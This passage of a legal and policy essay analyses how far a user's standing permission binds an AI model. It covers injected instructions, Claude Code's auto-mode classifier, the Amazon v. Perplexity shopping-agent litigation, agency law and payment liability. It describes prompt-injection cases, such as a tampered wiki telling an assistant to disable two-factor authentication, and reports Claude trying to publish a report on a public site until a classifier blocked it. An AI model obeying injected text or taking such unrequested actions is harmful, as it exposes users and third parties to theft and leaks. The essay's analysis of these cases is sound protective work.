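- ignore those that clearly have nothing to do with the task;
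- follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk;
- ask about those that she may have intended but that could cause serious side effects;
- otherwise make its best guess and point out prominently that it was guessing.

Even explicit delegation has limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to carry out new security procedures from the company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page to call for turning off two-factor authentication and giving outsiders administrator access. The assistant should get the user's confirmation before changing anything. Similarly, if Ana told her assistant to do whatever her suppliers ask, it could handle routine requests but should still check with her about a signed contract. Telling it never to check with her probably wouldn't change this, because the duty to check also comes from a root rule.

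Another root rule is even harder to reconcile with "always". The user and the assistant must share a clear understanding of what the assistant may do on its own, including a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new arrangement. Read literally, the rule excludes a permission with no end date, even if Ana wants one. Yet OpenAI offers an "Always allow" button in ChatGPT, and a user looking at it would have no way of knowing about the timer. The company says that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec and that the document describes the model, not the whole product.

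Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, starts from a similar default. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to do what the user wants. If another AI agent passes on an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat this as a report that somebody approved, and should check any consequential approval against other information. Agents also can't broaden an approval by passing it down a chain.

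Under the constitution, Claude should lean towards autonomy when a legal activity would endanger only the person asking. That favours honouring Ana's waiver as long as the danger is only hers.

These documents guide a model that may confuse one speaker with another, so the software around it also needs limits. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve certain acts, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To do one of these things, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to a company drive failed. The classifier blocked this, and the software prompted the user to decide what to do next.

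This kind of limit is much easier to defend than a ban on the user. If she runs the command herself, she gets what she wanted, the classifier goes on reviewing everything else, and it is clear who decided. Leaving auto mode is a worse option, because it also restores her old allow-rules, and she may forget to switch back. Ana could similarly forward the contract from her own mailbox, which takes under a minute and would rarely be necessary. But "do it yourself" amounts to a refusal for someone who relies on an assistant because a disability makes ordinary software hard to use. That user would need another way to confirm the act that the assistant couldn't operate.

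People who have never written a program will soon encounter these limits too. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several paid plans. Organizations can also add prohibitions that hold even when an employee asks for an exception, which makes sense if the organization bears some of the risk.

### People who haven't accepted the risk

Most email accounts contain other people's business. The contract that Ana's assistant proposes to send belongs to her employer and may include the supplier's prices. Her employer can authorize her to send it, but unless such decisions are part of her job, she can't accept for her employer the risk that a stranger will get it. Her mailbox also holds things that people told her in confidence. If a false account number gets into the meeting notes, a colleague who has never used the assistant may pay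 the thief. Feinberg's argument for leaving Ana alone covers harm to herself, but not harm to these other people, who haven't consented.

There is a fair argument against requiring consent from everyone who writes to Ana. They already take the risk that she will be careless, and nobody expects her to ask their permission before she travels with a laptop she might leave on a train. But people do expect reasonable care, and an assistant that ignores all signs of tampering probably falls short of that when it handles contracts or payments. Ana's waiver could reasonably cover her own holiday bookings, while the company's rules would still apply to the company's documents.

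### Amazon and the shopping agents

Ana also can't give permission on behalf of a website, even when she has an account there. The most important case so far concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an agent that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't allowed to use the Amazon store, and it repeated this after the launch. Perplexity chose not to send the signal that would have identified the agent and let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

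In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon an injunction against Perplexity. According to the law firm Cooley in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court found that an agent's continued access to accounts may be illegal if the website prohibits it, even with the user's permission. Under that ruling, Ana's permission would not have been enough on any site that objected.

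The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, removed the injunction on August 4. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for a panel of three that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers at all. The reasoning went like this:

1. Comet runs on the user's own machine. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.
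2. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's servers directly.
3. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization, and this means a person or an organization. The agent is only a tool.
4. The user is therefore the one who enters the store, with the agent's help.

The panel added that the Act is mainly a criminal law, so courts should resolve real ambiguity against liability. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

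The panel didn't decide whether a customer's permission could stand in for Amazon's, because it had found that Perplexity hadn't entered. In an earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the same court held a company liable for continuing to generate messages on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to take part. In that case, the court simply assumed that the company was accessing Facebook's computers. Smith also left open tort claims and cases with different facts, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

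Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider a ruling. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant Muse on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorized agent was breaking conditions they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. That accusation could matter because the panel based its decision only on the facts in front of it.

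Muse may also be in a weaker position than Comet under the hacking laws, though no court has decided this. It works on a virtual computer instead of in a browser on the user's own machine. If that computer belongs to Meta, Meta's equipment does contact Amazon's, and the second step of the panel's reasoning doesn't apply to Muse.

A site that turns agents away may be protecting its sales as much as its customers, and Amazon has both motives. It told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages, and it has its own agent products. The panel thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* explains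 that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading.

Even so, Ana can't waive the site's objection on its behalf. She can decide what her assistant does with her account, but the site can still decide whether to keep serving an account that an assistant uses. If her assistant hides what it is, she may lose an account she needs, even though she never chose to deceive anyone.

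### When an ended permission still binds her

The law of agency protects another kind of outsider, someone who relied on a permission that had already ended. An agent has apparent authority if something her principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that she may act for the principal. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, this apparent authority can outlast her actual authority. It ends when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that she may act for the principal.

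Suppose a human secretary has ordered Ana's stationery from the same shop for two years. On Friday Ana tells her to stop, but nobody tells the shop, and on Monday the secretary places another order. Ana has to pay the shop, but she may be able to recover the money from the secretary. This is reasonable, because Ana could have warned the shop, and the shop had no way of knowing that the secretary had been told to stop.

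An assistant could put Ana in the same position even if she hasn't ended anything. Under the reasoning of section 3.09, its authority to place an order may lapse when it reads a hostile message. A shop that then receives the order from her usual address sees nothing odd and could hold her to it. Apparent authority wouldn't help the attacker enforce a contract against Ana, because he knows the assistant isn't doing what she wants, but it might make her pay an honest shop for laptops delivered to his address.

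How far these rules apply to software is uncertain. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so strictly speaking it has no authority to lose. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets programs form contracts even if no human reviewed the terms. Ana might be worse off under this approach than if she had hired a secretary. A court would ask whether the secretary went beyond her authority and whether the shop should have noticed, but it might treat everything a program did as Ana's own act.

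A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), where the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and made the airline pay. That is fair to customers, who can't negotiate with a chatbot's designers. It is less obviously fair when Ana is the one using the tool and a large company relies on what it does. A court could still protect her by considering what the company should have noticed, such as an order for 4,000 staplers from an office of ten people.

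### Who bears the loss from a payment

In the US, Regulation E sets rules for electronic transfers made from a consumer's bank account without her permission. A transfer is unauthorized if someone else starts it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. If a thief uses her card or code, she can usually lose no more than $50 when she reports the theft within two business days of learning about it, or $500 when she takes longer. She can lose more if she fails to report transfers that appear on her statement.

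A customer loses the protection if she gave the other person access herself. The official commentary mentions family members and co-workers who exceed the authority she gave them. Suppose Ana gives a cousin her card and code to buy groceries, and he withdraws $900. She bears the whole loss, and any later ones, until she tells the bank that he is no longer authorized. Telling only the cousin isn't enough. Someone who got the card from her by fraud doesn't count as a person she gave it to, so those transfers remain unauthorized.

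Credit cards have a separate $50 limit on the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use, but it doesn't apply if the person using the card had apparent authority. In Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems (1991), a company let a pilot use its fuel card for some flights, and he also used it for flights the company hadn't approved. A federal appeals court held that the company couldn't rely on the limit because giving him the card had made him look authorized to the sellers.

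Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. She can consent to a series of payments and later withdraw that consent, after which any further payment in the series is unauthorized. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that somebody used her login doesn't necessarily prove that she consented. But she bears the whole loss if she failed to keep her login safe, deliberately or through gross negligence.

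The directive also lets customers reclaim some payments that the recipient collects, such as a gym's monthly charge. A customer can reclaim the charge within eight weeks if she didn't agree to an exact amount and it is more than she could reasonably have expected from her past spending and the circumstances. This comes close to limiting a standing permission to what the person would have had in mind. The rule wouldn't cover a transfer that Ana's assistant started, though, because the recipient didn't collect it.

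Suppose a hostile message persuades Ana's assistant to pay a thief from her personal account. The result depends on who legally made the payment.

| Who made the payment | US Regulation E | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, using a tool | She bears the loss | The bank can argue that she consented through the tool |
| The company that runs the assistant, using access she gave it | She bears the loss until she notifies the bank | Unauthorized if it went beyond her consent, but sharing her login may count as gross negligence |
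| The attacker, working through the assistant | Unauthorized, so her loss is limited | Unauthorized, so the bank refunds her unless she was grossly negligent |

Each answer has some support. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so the assistant can't be the one Ana gave access to, though the company behind it can be. If a court adopted the Ninth Circuit's idea that the user acts through the agent, Ana would have made the payment herself and would lose her protection. Smith limited the ruling to access under the hacking laws, so no court has to adopt that idea here. A court might find it more natural to compare the attacker to a burglar who sits down at Ana's computer and sends himself money. The comparison is imperfect because a burglar chooses every step, while here a model interpreted the attacker's message and then used powers that Ana had deliberately given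 it.

The law on scams doesn't settle the matter either. US rules generally protect a customer if a thief steals her code, but not if he talks her into sending the money herself. Neither happened to Ana. A planned EU regulation, which negotiators provisionally agreed on in November 2025, would extend refunds to customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. It wouldn't cover a thief who fools an assistant by posing as a supplier.

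Ana can't waive her rights under the statute behind Regulation E, because US law voids any agreement in which a consumer gives them up. The EU directive also stops banks from using contracts to avoid its consumer protections. So her bank couldn't treat "my permission stands whatever it reads" as giving up her right to a refund. It could use the same words as evidence that she had authorized the payment, and if she had, she would have no right to a refund. If the money came from her employer's account, Regulation E wouldn't apply, because it covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

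While these questions remain open, a button that ends the assistant's permission should also cancel the token that gives access to the account, tell the bank, and offer to notify the shops and suppliers the assistant has been dealing with. Otherwise Ana could switch off the permission on Friday and still owe money for an order that was already in the queue.
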